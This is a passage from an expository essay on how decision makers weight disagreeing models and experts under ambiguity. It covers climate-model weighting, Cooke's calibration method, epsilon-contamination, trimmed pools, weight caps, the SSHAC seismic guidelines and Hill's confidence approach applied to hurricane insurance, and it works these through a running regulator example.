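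D stays in the set but no longer determines the decision, at least while its predicted loss is 20. If D predicted a loss of 100, the average would be only 6.1, but the smooth rule would give about 62. Giving D a small weight therefore limits its influence much more for a regulator who uses the average than for one who dislikes ambiguity.

Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026) apply the method to 37 CMIP6 models in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, published in August. They estimate how much warming follows from each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted. Using each model's own simulations, they fit a straight line between cumulative emissions and temperature. They then check how closely that line matches observed temperatures from 2016 to 2024 and give the model a weight proportional to

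(σ²)^(−*n*/2),

where σ² is the average squared error and *n* is the number of years, which is nine.

Jiang and colleagues' central estimate is 0.58°C, with a 90 per cent range of 0.37 to 0.79°C, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C and 0.27 to 0.63°C. They prefer weights that change gradually because screening can discard useful models. But their weights fall steeply as error grows. A model whose typical error is twice another's gets 1/512 of the other's weight, and with 18 years of data it would get about 1/262,000. Seven of the 37 models already have weights close to zero. So in practice the method also excludes models, and it excludes more as data accumulate, even if the one that remains is wrong.

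Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier application by Elias Massoud and colleagues, which chose weights so that the ensemble matched the IPCC's ranges for climate sensitivity and TCR. This is a convenient way to make a set of models consistent with an expert assessment, but the weighted ensemble's output can't then count as further evidence for that assessment.

Römer and colleagues show how such weights affect policy. They built emulators of 31 CMIP6 models and connected each to a version of the DICE economy. Taken one at a time, the models imply that industrial carbon emissions should end anywhere from 2050 to 2120. A planner who gives every model equal weight and maximises expected welfare ends them in 2075, although only 30 per cent of the models imply this on their own. Losses in the hottest models are large enough to bring the date forward.

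They then add a concern for robustness. The planner considers departures from the initial weights π*, and pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new weights. For a given policy, the weight on model θ becomes proportional to

π*(θ) exp(−*V*(θ)/κ),

where *V*(θ) is welfare if θ is right. A smaller κ means a stronger concern, and shifts more weight towards the models with the worst results. With equal initial weights and κ = 5, the strongest concern they consider, emissions end in 2060.

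When the initial weights reflect how well each model matches temperatures from 1900 to 2014, robustness has much less effect, and only the strongest concern makes a large difference. This is because the formula multiplies each initial weight by the shift, and the hottest models start with very little weight. The regulator's smooth rule behaves in the same way. With *a* = 0.1, it raises D's effective weight from 25 to 58 per cent when the initial weights are equal, but only from 2 to 10 per cent with the likelihood weights.

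A nominally very cautious planner can still follow a policy close to the ordinary one if an earlier step has given the worrying models little weight. Römer and colleagues find that changing the weights matters little for a planner who maximises expected welfare, but a lot for one who wants robustness. Their exact dates are less certain than this pattern, because the planner commits to a path in 2020 and never revises it, and because there is no agreed way to set κ.

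The choice of weighting formula is equally unsettled. Römer and colleagues make the weight inversely proportional to the square of the summed squared errors, so a model with errors twice as large gets 1/16 of the weight, compared with 1/512 in Jiang and colleagues' method. Weighting by fit to 1900–2014 lowers projected warming relative to the unweighted projections, while weighting by fit to 2016–2024 raises it. GISS-E2-1-G, the model with the most weight in Jiang and colleagues' analysis, has a TCR of 1.8°C, below Gyuleva and colleagues' entire range.

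### Testing experts before counting them

A public body that relies on experts can test them. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method in which experts answer questions about the policy problem and calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being too low.

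If her probabilities are sound, about 90 per cent of the true answers should fall between her outer values, half of those on each side of the middle one. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With 20 questions, and misses divided evenly between the two ends, the scores are:

| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
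|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Above it, her weight is her calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, so she can't do well merely by giving very wide ones. In the usual version, the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions. This takes the choice away from anyone with a stake in the policy, although someone still picks the questions. The number of questions also matters, because an expert who misses 40 per cent of the time scores 0.006 on twenty questions but 0.10 on ten, which might be enough to pass.

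A weighting method looks better than it is when the same questions are used to choose the weights and to test them. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke took 33 professional studies, chose the weights using 80 per cent of the calibration questions, and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration with narrowness. They did so because their forecasts were much narrower, although their calibration was worse. Robert Clemen had earlier found no clear advantage for performance weights on unseen questions in a smaller group of studies.

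This is encouraging for a decision maker who wants one accurate and informative distribution, but it is weaker support for using the cut-off to build a set for maxmin, where the main danger is a range that is too narrow. Whatever the decision rule, the method has the advantage of ignoring an expert's answer to the policy question, so it can pass someone with an alarming view who knows the limits of her knowledge and fail an overconfident expert with a conventional view.

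### From past fit to new conditions

Cooke's method works only if skill on the calibration questions carries over to the policy questions, and tests on held-out calibration questions can't establish that. Jiang and colleagues' checks have the same limit. They used weights fitted to the first few years after 2015 to predict temperatures up to 2024, and weights fitted to 2016–2024 to reconstruct warming from 1961 to 2014. Both checks gave good results, but the projections that matter for policy run to 2100, in a climate warmer than any in those records.

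One of Epstein and Schneider's examples shows that the probability of the next outcome can remain uncertain even with unlimited data. A series of urns each contains five balls. A coin toss at the start fixes the colour of one ball, black or white, for every urn. Before each draw, a new administrator replaces the other four with any mix that includes at least one ball of each colour. Someone who watches enough draws can work out the colour of the permanent ball. If it is black, the next urn contains between two and four black balls, so the chance of drawing black is anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent, and more draws would not narrow that range.

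Their rule assumes that the same mechanism produces the data in every period and has no memory. They apply it to stock returns, where this assumption is common. The assumption fits climate much less well, because the oceans store heat and this year's temperature depends on decades of emissions. It would also fail for an activity that changes as it grows.

Suppose the regulator's past cases were twelve small trials, none of which led to an accident. If D claims that permitting causes accidents 20 per cent of the time at any scale, these trials count heavily against it. But D might instead claim that the risk is 2 per cent in small trials, as A predicts, and 20 per cent once the activity is widespread. The trial results then have the same likelihood under A and D, so no value of α could remove D without also removing A.

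This lets D's supporters protect it from any test by saying that the danger arises only in conditions nobody has observed. The regulator can reasonably ask them for a mechanism that would make risk grow with scale, and for some other observation that would be surprising without that mechanism. Climate research offers examples of both kinds of evidence. The last ice age tests models in a climate very different from today's. The two parts of the energy imbalance depend on processes that also affect future warming, whereas the total looks like the more natural test but provides almost no information about sensitivity.

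## Can an outlier be admitted with limited influence?

Even if the regulator has no evidence for excluding D, it can limit how much D affects the decision. One method gives a doubtful model a fixed share of the weight. Another drops the highest and lowest figures before averaging the rest. A third starts with equal weights and allows only small departures from them.

### Giving the worst case a fixed share

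Epsilon-contamination starts with a reference distribution *P*, the decision maker's best single estimate. She gives *P* a weight of 1 − ε and leaves the remaining ε for any distribution *Q* in some wider class. Her prior set contains every mixture of the form

(1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*.

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so under such a mixture an action *d* is worth (1 − ε)EU_P(*d*) + εEU_Q(*d*). The first term is the same for every member of the set. The worst member is therefore the one with the worst *Q*, and the maxmin value is

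V(*d*) = (1 − ε) EU_P(*d*) + ε min_Q EU_Q(*d*).

Suppose the regulator takes the average of A, B and C as its reference and allows only D to contaminate it. With a single contaminant, the rule is a weighted average, so the regulator restricts once ε exceeds 0.32, as it did earlier when it averaged the models.

The threshold changes a lot if the regulator allows other distributions to contaminate the reference. In the accident version of the example, the worst distribution makes an accident certain, with a loss of 100.

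| What may contaminate the reference | The regulator restricts if ε is above |
|---|---|
| D only | 0.32 |
| Any distribution, if permitting can cause a loss of up to 100 | 0.05 |
| Any distribution, if permitting can cause a loss of up to 5,000 | 0.0009 |
| Any distribution, if either action can cause a loss of up to 100 | never |

In the last row, both actions have the same worst case, so contamination adds equally to both and the choice depends only on the reference. The low thresholds in the rows above depend on assuming that restricting carries a sure loss of 10. So the regulator needs to specify both ε and what may contaminate its estimate of each action.

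A disaster that A, B and C all treat as impossible still counts if any distribution may contaminate the reference, but not under the misspecification criterion.

### From Ellsberg to a set of axioms

Ellsberg proposed a rule of this kind in his 1961 paper. The decision maker has a best estimate of the probabilities and a set of other distributions that she finds reasonable. She gives each action the score

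ρ × (expected payoff under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected payoff over the reasonable set),

where ρ is her confidence in the estimate. Take his urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, a prize of $100 and ρ = 0.75. A bet on red is worth $33 and a bet on black $25. If yellow also wins, the bet that includes red is worth $58 and the one that includes black $67. The rule therefore reproduces the switch that violates the sure-thing principle.

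The statistician Peter Huber used the same mixture in 1964 to study measurements that mostly follow a bell curve, with a fraction ε coming from an unknown source, such as a misread instrument. A single extreme value can badly distort an ordinary average. Huber looked for the estimate with the smallest variance under the most harmful contamination. The one he found treats observations near the centre normally but limits the influence of those beyond a cut-off. Huber treated the contamination as error and protected the estimate from it, whereas a maxmin decision-maker treats it as a possibility that might be true and gives the worst case weight ε in the decision.

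In 1986 James Berger and Mark Berliner applied contamination to Bayesian priors. They asked how much a conclusion could change if the stated prior were slightly wrong, since people can rarely state a prior exactly. Allowing every distribution to contaminate the stated prior brings in priors nobody would hold, such as one that puts all its probability on a single value, so they also studied narrower classes, including distributions with only one peak.

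*An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) gives ε-contamination a behavioural foundation. It takes five axioms from David Schmeidler's work on ambiguity and adds two. Under one of the new axioms, no action can be better than a lottery that gives the action's best possible outcome with probability 1 − ε and its worst with probability ε.

For the other, they use the fact that every action is as good as some lottery with probability ε of the action's worst outcome and probability 1 − ε of a fixed outcome. The axiom requires these fixed outcomes to combine as they would in ordinary expected utility, whatever the worst outcomes are. A person satisfies all seven axioms exactly when she ranks each action *f* by

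(1 − ε) E_μ[*u*(*f*)] + ε minₛ *u*(*f*(*s*)),

for a unique reference distribution μ. Setting ε to zero gives standard expected utility.

The ceiling can make the models in the reference irrelevant to the regulator's decision, even when ε looks modest. Permitting causes no loss at best and a loss of 100 at worst, so with ε = 0.1 it can never be better than a sure loss of 10. If ε is any higher, the regulator restricts even if A, B and C all put the chance of an accident at zero.

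The theorem applies only when every distribution may contaminate the reference, so it doesn't directly support contamination by D alone. Neither it nor the maxmin theorem determines which reference or ε a public body should adopt. The choice of reference can matter as much as ε. If the regulator took D as its reference and allowed A, B and C to contaminate it, the regulator would restrict at any ε below 0.83.

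### Trimming the extremes

Even with a fixed weight, D's influence grows with the loss it predicts. At ε = 0.1, D changes the advice if it predicts a loss above 52. Trimming removes this effect by dropping the same number of forecasts from each end and averaging the rest. Trimming one forecast from each end of A to D drops the losses of 2 and 20 and leaves an average of 7. The regulator permits, and would still permit if D predicted a loss of 2,000.

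Trimming is simple and doesn't require anyone to name the outlier. But dropping one forecast from each end shifts the average when the forecasts are lopsided. D is further from the middle than A, so trimming lowers the average from 9 to 7.

Trimming is also vulnerable to copies. With a second copy of D, the forecasts are 2, 6, 8, 20 and 20. Dropping one from each end leaves 6, 8 and 20, which average 11.3, so the regulator restricts. If the regulator drops *k* forecasts from each end, a camp can keep at least one version of an extreme model in the average by submitting *k* + 1 versions. The regulator should therefore check for shared ancestry among the models before trimming.

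Victor Richmond Jose, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Kenneth Lichtendahl studied trimming for full probability distributions in a 2014 paper on trimmed opinion pools. An opinion pool is an average of several people's distributions. Its variance has two parts:

variance of the pool = average variance of the individuals + variance of their means.

Suppose four forecasters have means of 2, 6, 8 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 4. Their pool has a variance of 16 + 45 = 61 and a standard deviation of 7.8. If each forecaster already states her uncertainty correctly, the pool is too wide, because it adds the disagreement between them to that uncertainty. Dropping the forecasters with the lowest and highest means reduces the standard deviation to 4.1.

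But forecasters are often overconfident, and if they are also similar to one another, their pooled forecast can be too narrow. In that case, Jose and colleagues recommend dropping forecasters from the middle and keeping the extremes. Here that would leave forecasts with means of 2 and 20, and the pooled forecast would have a standard deviation of 9.8. The regulator's average loss from permitting would be 11, so it would restrict. Whether the regulator trims the ends or the middle can therefore decide the policy, and choosing well requires knowing how overconfident the panel is.

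Jose and colleagues tested their methods on surveys of professional forecasters in the United States and Europe, and found that trimmed pools can outperform the plain average. Forecasters in these surveys answer similar questions about quantities such as inflation and economic growth many times and soon learn the outcomes, so an analyst can measure their overconfidence and trim accordingly. Without such a record, the result is only weak evidence for trimming D. It is even weaker for a regulator that uses maxmin, because trimming would leave 8 as its largest loss, the same as excluding D.

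### Keeping the weights close to equal

Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014) propose a limit on weights in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*. They start with equal weights for *N* experts and consider all weights *p* that satisfy

√[ Σₙ (*p*ₙ − 1/*N*)² ] ≤ *b*.

The decision maker chooses *b*, the furthest she will let the weights move from equality. For each action, she finds the best and worst expected results within that limit. She then averages the two, with weight α on the worst and 1 − α on the best, so a higher α means more pessimism.

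In the regulator's case, the losses from permitting under A to D differ from their average of 9 by −7, −3, −1 and 11. The squares of these differences add up to 180, and the square root of 180 is 13.4. The most harmful change in the weights is proportional to the differences, so the worst-case loss is

9 + 13.4*b*.

This formula holds until *b* is about 0.48, when A's weight reaches zero. After that the loss rises more slowly, reaching 20 when *b* is 0.87 and D can have all the weight. A fully pessimistic regulator (α = 1) restricts once *b* exceeds 0.075, when D's weight has risen only from 25 to 31 per cent. With α = 0.75 the threshold doubles to 0.15. With α = 0.5 the best and worst cases cancel out, and the loss stays at 9 for any *b* up to about 0.3.

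A value of *b* is hard to interpret on its own, but it implies a maximum weight for any one expert:

1/*N* + *b*√[(*N* − 1)/*N*].

This gives the regulator a more natural way to choose. If it sets *b* so that no model can have more than 30 per cent of the weight, the worst-case loss is 9.8 and the regulator permits. If the maximum is 35 per cent, the loss is 10.5 and the regulator restricts. Athanassoglou and Bosetti give a similar formula for groups, so the decision maker can also limit the combined weight of any two or three experts.

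Readers who reject ambiguity aversion could still use *b* to test equal weighting. They would start with equal weights and raise *b* until the advice changes. If a small increase is enough, equal weighting isn't a safe basis for the decision, and the panel's weights deserve more thought. The regulator's advice changes when *b* reaches 0.075, out of a possible 0.87, which is a clear warning.

### Fourteen experts on solar power

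Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied the method to European research on solar power. In a survey from 2010–11, sixteen experts estimated the cost of solar electricity in 2030 under three levels of public research spending, and fourteen gave answers consistent with the laws of probability. An economic model converted each possible cost into a benefit for the European Union. The benefits were zero if the cost stayed above 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, but rose steeply below about 7.

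The table shows net benefits in billions of dollars. The extremes allow any weights at all, so one expert can have all the weight.

| Research spending until 2030 | Equal weights | Worst extreme | Best extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| 50% higher | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| 100% higher | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

In the worst case, the research brings almost no benefit and the public loses the whole cost of the programme, so pure maxmin over individual experts favours current spending. But doubling the budget is best for almost every other combination of *b* and α, and the 50 per cent increase is never best. Keeping current spending is best only if the decision maker is both very pessimistic and willing to ignore most of the panel.

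This result is much more robust than the regulator's, and Athanassoglou and Bosetti report that it also holds for many subsets of the experts. It fails for three of the fourteen. On their estimates alone, doubling is never the best choice, and the 50 per cent increase usually is. By the formula for groups, these three can't have all the weight unless *b* is above about 0.51, so a moderate cap keeps them in the analysis without letting them decide the result.

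A referee gave Athanassoglou and Bosetti an example of how such a cap can fail. One expert thinks a container of water is freezing, another thinks it is boiling, and one of them must be right. Athanassoglou and Bosetti warn that with a small *b*, the analysis will treat the water as tepid and never consider either expert's own view. They recommend either a *b* of about 0.71, which lets the analysis consider each expert's distribution on its own, or a different method.

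An equal mixture of the two distributions gives even chances of freezing and boiling, and only its average is tepid. If the decision uses the average temperature, an action suited to tepid water could be wrong for both freezing and boiling water. Even when the analyst uses the full distribution, a small *b* rules out the case in which one expert is entirely right, which is the case a maxmin decision maker worries about. The cap makes more sense when each expert may be partly right, as with the cost of a technology, than when one of two incompatible theories must be correct.

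The next table compares the three methods for a fully pessimistic regulator. The comparison uses ε = 0.1 with D as the only contaminant, trims one forecast from each end, and sets *b* = 0.05. Each cell gives the loss from permitting, which the regulator compares with 10.

| Method | D predicts a loss of 20 | D predicts a loss of 100 | D predicts 20 and someone adds a copy of D |
|---|---|---|---|
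| Contamination | 6.8: permit | 14.8: restrict | 6.8: permit |
| Trimming | 7: permit | 7: permit | 11.3: restrict |
| Cap on weights | 9.7: permit | 33.1: restrict | 12.0: restrict |

Adding copies of D does not affect the result under contamination or plain maxmin, and exaggeration does not affect it under trimming. The cap is vulnerable to both, because it starts from equal weights, which already give D a quarter of the total.

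### One expert in an earthquake study

American nuclear regulators faced this problem in the late 1980s. A seismic hazard analysis estimates the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It requires estimates of where and how often earthquakes occur, and of how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so experts can interpret the limited data in very different ways.

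Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites with nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It used separate panels for earthquake sources and ground motion, questioned the experts individually, and then combined their answers. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, did a parallel study of most of the same sites. It organised its earthquake-source experts into teams, while its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

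The NRC had two official-looking estimates of the hazard at the same plants. The mean hazard differed significantly between the two studies at most sites, but the medians were much closer. Livermore's mean was higher largely because one of its five ground-motion experts expected such strong shaking that his model dominated the average.

*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) explains that under equal weights one very high estimate can dominate the mean, because estimates of rare shaking can differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The mean may then match no expert's view of what the expert community believes, not even the outlier's.

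An unusually high estimate can multiply the mean, but an unusually low one has much less effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 21 in 100,000, while the median remains 1 in 100,000. If the fifth expert's estimate were instead a hundred times lower than the others', the mean would fall by only about a fifth.

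The outlier doesn't fully explain the gap, which Budnitz and colleagues attribute to differences in both the experts' inputs and the procedures for combining them. They say that several follow-up studies also failed to explain it completely. EPRI's procedure was not neutral either. No outside expert could dominate its ground-motion results because its analysts had already decided which models to use and how much weight to give them.

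### The SSHAC guidelines

The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI responded by setting up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. They designed a procedure for future studies, with four levels of effort, rather than ruling on which study was right. At the highest level, a person or small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs a panel of experts and takes responsibility for the combined result.

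The panel must represent the range of views that the whole community of informed experts would hold. After the panel has discussed all the main models and data, each expert gives her own estimate and its uncertainty. She then estimates what the wider community would conclude if it had the same information. An expert can therefore defend an unusual estimate while admitting that most colleagues would disagree with it.

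Budnitz and colleagues expected these discussions to make equal weights acceptable in most cases, because the experts would have seen the same evidence and corrected their misunderstandings. They allow exceptions for an "outlier expert", whose interpretation is very different from the rest of the panel's and, in the view of the facilitator and the other panellists, isn't supported by solid data or reasoning. One example from a past study was an expert who gave a probability of one to earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale throughout the north-western United States.

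On a panel of five, equal weighting gives such an expert one fifth of the total. If the expert agrees that only one specialist in a hundred would share the view, Budnitz and colleagues suggest a weight of about 1/100. In the invented example, that weight would reduce the mean from 21 to 2 in 100,000, which is still twice the estimate of the other four experts.

They also give an argument for reducing the weight of someone who accepts only one model and refuses to evaluate the alternatives. Suppose four experts join a panel of five, one sharing the view of each original member except the dissenter. If all nine experts get equal weight, the dissenter's position gets 1/9 and each of the others gets 2/9. This argument works only if the new experts would side with the majority, so the facilitator needs evidence of what people outside the panel think.

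That evidence is hard to get. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) reviewed ten years of experience in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*. They regard interaction between experts as central to the process, whereas older methods kept experts independent. But they acknowledge that the guidelines include no way to measure whether a study has captured the community's views. Discussion can remove mistakes, but it can also make experts' views converge for social reasons, and the final distribution may look the same in both cases.

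The guidelines have nevertheless become standard practice. The NRC says the process, including two later sets of more detailed guidance, has been consistently applied to both the earthquake-source and ground-motion parts of hazard studies.

The hazard maps for the 2023 US national seismic model average the results of many combinations of assumptions, called branches. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* warns that outlier branches can dominate the average, so it compares the mean with the median and maps the mean's position within the full range of results. Users can then find places where a few branches largely determine the mean, without removing those branches or changing their weights.

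### Early warnings and dictators

Critics can object that these methods suppress early warnings. The first experts to recognise a new danger may be few, and their estimates will be far from everyone else's. Trimming removes those estimates only because they are outliers. A weight of 1/100 reflects how few experts share a view, and they may be few because the evidence is new. Budnitz and colleagues present it as an advantage that the facilitator has to judge only whether a position is representative, not whether it is correct, but correctness matters more for a safety decision.

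The procedure has safeguards against this. An expert who can support an unusual view with good data isn't an outlier under the committee's definition, however far the estimate is from the rest. Budnitz and colleagues also want dissenters to have every opportunity to defend their position to the panel and its reviewers. The rules they quote for removing experts from a study of Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, concern conduct: not doing the work, disrupting meetings or insisting on one theory regardless of the data.

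The last of these grounds is open to abuse, because the majority may dismiss a dissenter as stubborn when the dissenter has seen a danger that the others missed. The majority also helps judge whether the dissenter's reasoning is sound, but a separate reviewer who doesn't share its view would judge that better.

A person giving a warning may also ask for the process. In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024), Bird told California's utilities regulator that earlier work had significantly underestimated earthquake activity near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. He argued that active faults may lie at shallow depths under the plant, and asked for a new SSHAC study of earthquake sources using up-to-date methods. His testimony doesn't establish that the hazard is higher, but it shows that a critic can see a structured panel as a way to be heard.

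Without a limit, one person could dictate the result. A single ground-motion expert could affect the estimated hazard at dozens of plants, and nobody had chosen that expert with such power in mind. For this reason, the three sponsors of the SSHAC report said that reducing an outlier's weight was preferable to strict equal weighting. Maxmin would give an outlier with the highest estimate even more influence than equal weighting does, because that estimate alone would determine the result.

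The regulator's example roughly shows what is lost by setting D's share too low. If the regulator treats ε as the initial probability that D is right, it can update ε with new evidence by Bayes' rule. At ε = 0.1 the regulator permits. If the next comparable case ends in an accident, D's probability rises to 29 per cent. The accident also makes C more credible than A, which raises the reference loss from 5.3 to 6.5. Permitting now has an expected loss of 10.5, so the regulator restricts.

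If D starts at 1/100, one accident raises its probability only to 4 per cent, and two in a row raise it to 10 per cent. The regulator continues to permit until a third accident in a row. Each accident costs 100, so the lower starting weight could lead to large losses if D is right, but the higher weight can lead the regulator to restrict after a single unlucky case if D is wrong. With a fixed cap that nobody updates, D's share would stay the same however many accidents occurred.

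## Can the set depend on what is at stake?

A cap on D's weight, or a rule for trimming extremes, applies equally to a small trial and a nationwide programme. The regulator could instead ignore D when little is at stake and take it into account when a mistake would be very serious. The decision theorist Brian Hill developed such a rule, which he and others call the confidence approach.

*Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) describes a regional governor who has to decide whether to permit a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. Meteorologists disagree somewhat about how likely the wind is to carry the fumes there, but the governor thinks 1 in 100,000 is a fair upper estimate, and he permits the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the site. Pollen would travel on the same winds, so the probability is the same, but the benefits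 and the worst possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor is no longer sure enough of the estimate to rely on it.

Maxmin with a fixed set of priors can't represent the governor's change of mind. If every gain and loss is a thousand times larger, every expected result is too, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Hill illustrates this with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are red.

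| | Small bet | Large bet |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the ball is blue | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Loss if the ball is red | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected result with 10 red balls | +$9,990 | +$9.99 million |
| Expected result with 10,000 red balls | −$100 | −$100,000 |

Under maxmin, the governor accepts both bets if his set reflects the advisers' estimate, and rejects both if it reflects only what he knows for certain. Hill thinks the governor could reasonably trust the advisers for the small bet but not for the large one.

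### Choosing the set by the stakes

The decision maker starts with a confidence ranking, a family of sets of distributions, each contained in the next. She holds a claim (for example, that the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent) at a given level of confidence if it is true under every distribution in that level's set. Larger sets correspond to more confidence, but fewer claims are true under all their distributions. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, compares the ranking to a scientific community with a few leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then all active researchers, and finally everyone. If only the leading scientists agree on a claim, the community holds it with limited confidence.

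She then grades the stakes of each action, which Hill measures by the worst outcome the action could have. A function that he calls the cautiousness coefficient, written here as *K*, assigns a set to each level of stakes, and never assigns a smaller set to higher stakes. Finally, she applies maxmin to the selected set. If σ(*d*) is the stakes of action *d*, its value is

V(*d*) = min over *P* in *K*(σ(*d*)) of EU_P(*d*).

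If *K* selects the same set for all stakes, the rule is ordinary maxmin. If *K* selects a single distribution when only a few dollars are at stake, the decision maker maximises expected utility in those cases, which partly answers the complaint that maxmin is too cautious.

Hill's axioms differ from Gilboa and Schmeidler's mainly in weakening certainty-independence. Suppose someone who cares only about expected amounts of money prefers a certain loss of $12.50 to a bet that might lose her $50. Under either version of the axiom, she must also prefer a certain loss of $250 to a bet that might lose her $1,000 in the same event. Certainty-independence also requires her to avoid the small bet if she avoids the large one, but Hill's weaker axiom does not.

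Suppose that, in the version of its problem where an accident causes a loss of 100, the regulator has to decide about a trial and about the same activity on a hundred times the scale. Its rule is to use models A, B and C for actions that could cause a loss of up to 1,000, and to add D for anything worse.

| | Trial | Full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome of permitting | 100 | 10,000 |
| Models used | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |
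| Largest expected loss from permitting | 8 | 2,000 |
| Loss from restricting | 10 | 1,000 |
| Advice | permit | restrict |

With a fixed set, maxmin would permit both activities if the set excluded D and restrict both if it included D.

Using only two sets is a simplification, because Hill's formal version requires the sets to grow without jumps as the stakes rise. The highest accident probability is 8 per cent in the smaller set and 20 per cent in the larger, so intermediate sets would go up to 9, 10 or 11 per cent. The regulator would start to restrict once the stakes were high enough to select a set that went above 10 per cent. D's influence therefore grows gradually with the stakes, whereas under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold D has either full influence or none.

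The smooth rule can also permit the trial and restrict the full-scale activity. If D has 10 per cent of the weight and *a* is 0.1, permitting the trial is equivalent to a sure loss of 8.4. At a hundred times the scale, the equivalent is about 1,977, which exceeds the loss of 1,000 from restricting. But the smooth rule needs a numerical weight for every model, while Hill's rule needs only a ranking of models by confidence and a decision about how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill's rule may therefore be easier to use for a panel that agrees D is the least credible model but can't agree on its probability.

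### Pricing hurricane insurance

In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) apply the approach to US hurricane insurance. The case comes from their work with scientists at a large UK-based insurer. Insurers often buy hurricane models from specialist firms. One leading firm, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), combines 13 models of how often hurricanes reach land.

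RMS starts with four models. Two use records of past landfalls, and two predict how many storms will form in the Atlantic and estimate how many will reach land. One model of each type also includes sea temperatures in the Indian and Pacific oceans. RMS then adds two variants of each model, which differ in how they explain the low number of hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s. One variant treats it as part of a natural cycle that could return. The other attributes it to particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, and predicts more landfalls because it doesn't assume another quiet phase. The thirteenth model assumes a constant long-term rate.

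RMS gives its customers a weighted average of these models. Roussos and colleagues object that the average hides how much the models disagree, and that there is too little data to choose the weights reliably. The standard database has about 300 storms, only a third of them major hurricanes, and at most 120 years of usable records. UK insurers, however, have to plan for losses rare enough that the insurers would go bust no more than once in 200 years. The weights also depend on which formula the analyst uses to score past predictions. Experts disagree about which formula to use, so averaging replaces the choice between models with a choice between formulas. Underwriters who distrust the average sometimes multiply it by an arbitrary safety factor.

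Roussos and colleagues illustrate an alternative with ten invented models. An insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in 2021. It has to hold $100,000 in capital at a cost of 5 per cent, so its minimum price is $5,000 plus the expected payout.

| Model, in order of score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
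| Chance of a hurricane (%) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

In the weighted average, the best-scoring model counts for about 24 per cent and the last four together for less than 10 per cent. Roussos and colleagues build the nested sets by starting with the best-scoring model and adding the others in order, which gives ten ranges. Ranges based on up to four models have low confidence, those based on five to eight have medium confidence, and the last two have high confidence. The insurer chooses the confidence level it needs and uses the narrowest range at that level. It decides that medium confidence is enough because it considers the stakes only moderately high: this contract is its whole business, but nobody's life depends on it. The narrowest medium-confidence range runs from 0.68 to 0.76 per cent, and under maxmin the insurer uses the upper figure.

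| Method | Chance used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

The cost of capital makes up most of these prices. If the insurer spread it over twenty contracts, the minimum price would be $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with the doubled average. Roussos and colleagues conclude that doubling the average makes insurers turn away business for no good reason. The probabilities in the example are invented, so it can't show that the higher price is too high. But the insurer can trace 0.76 per cent to a particular model and a stated level of confidence, while the factor of two has no such basis.

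The price also depends on how the insurer groups the models. If medium confidence required seven models instead of five, the minimum price would be $5,830. If someone submitted a copy of the best model and the insurer counted it separately, the copy would push the model that predicts 0.76 per cent out of the first five, and the price would fall to $5,740. Copies normally make no difference under maxmin, but they do here because the insurer sets its confidence levels by counting models.

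Roussos and colleagues adjusted the grouping themselves. High confidence initially required eight models, but the eighth was built for another region and its makers doubted it. Roussos and colleagues moved the boundary to nine models so that no decision would depend on the eighth. This raised the price at high confidence from $5,860 to $5,910. Doubts about a model with an alarming forecast therefore made the insurer more cautious, because the ninth model's forecast was even more alarming.

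### Bradley's case against a fixed set

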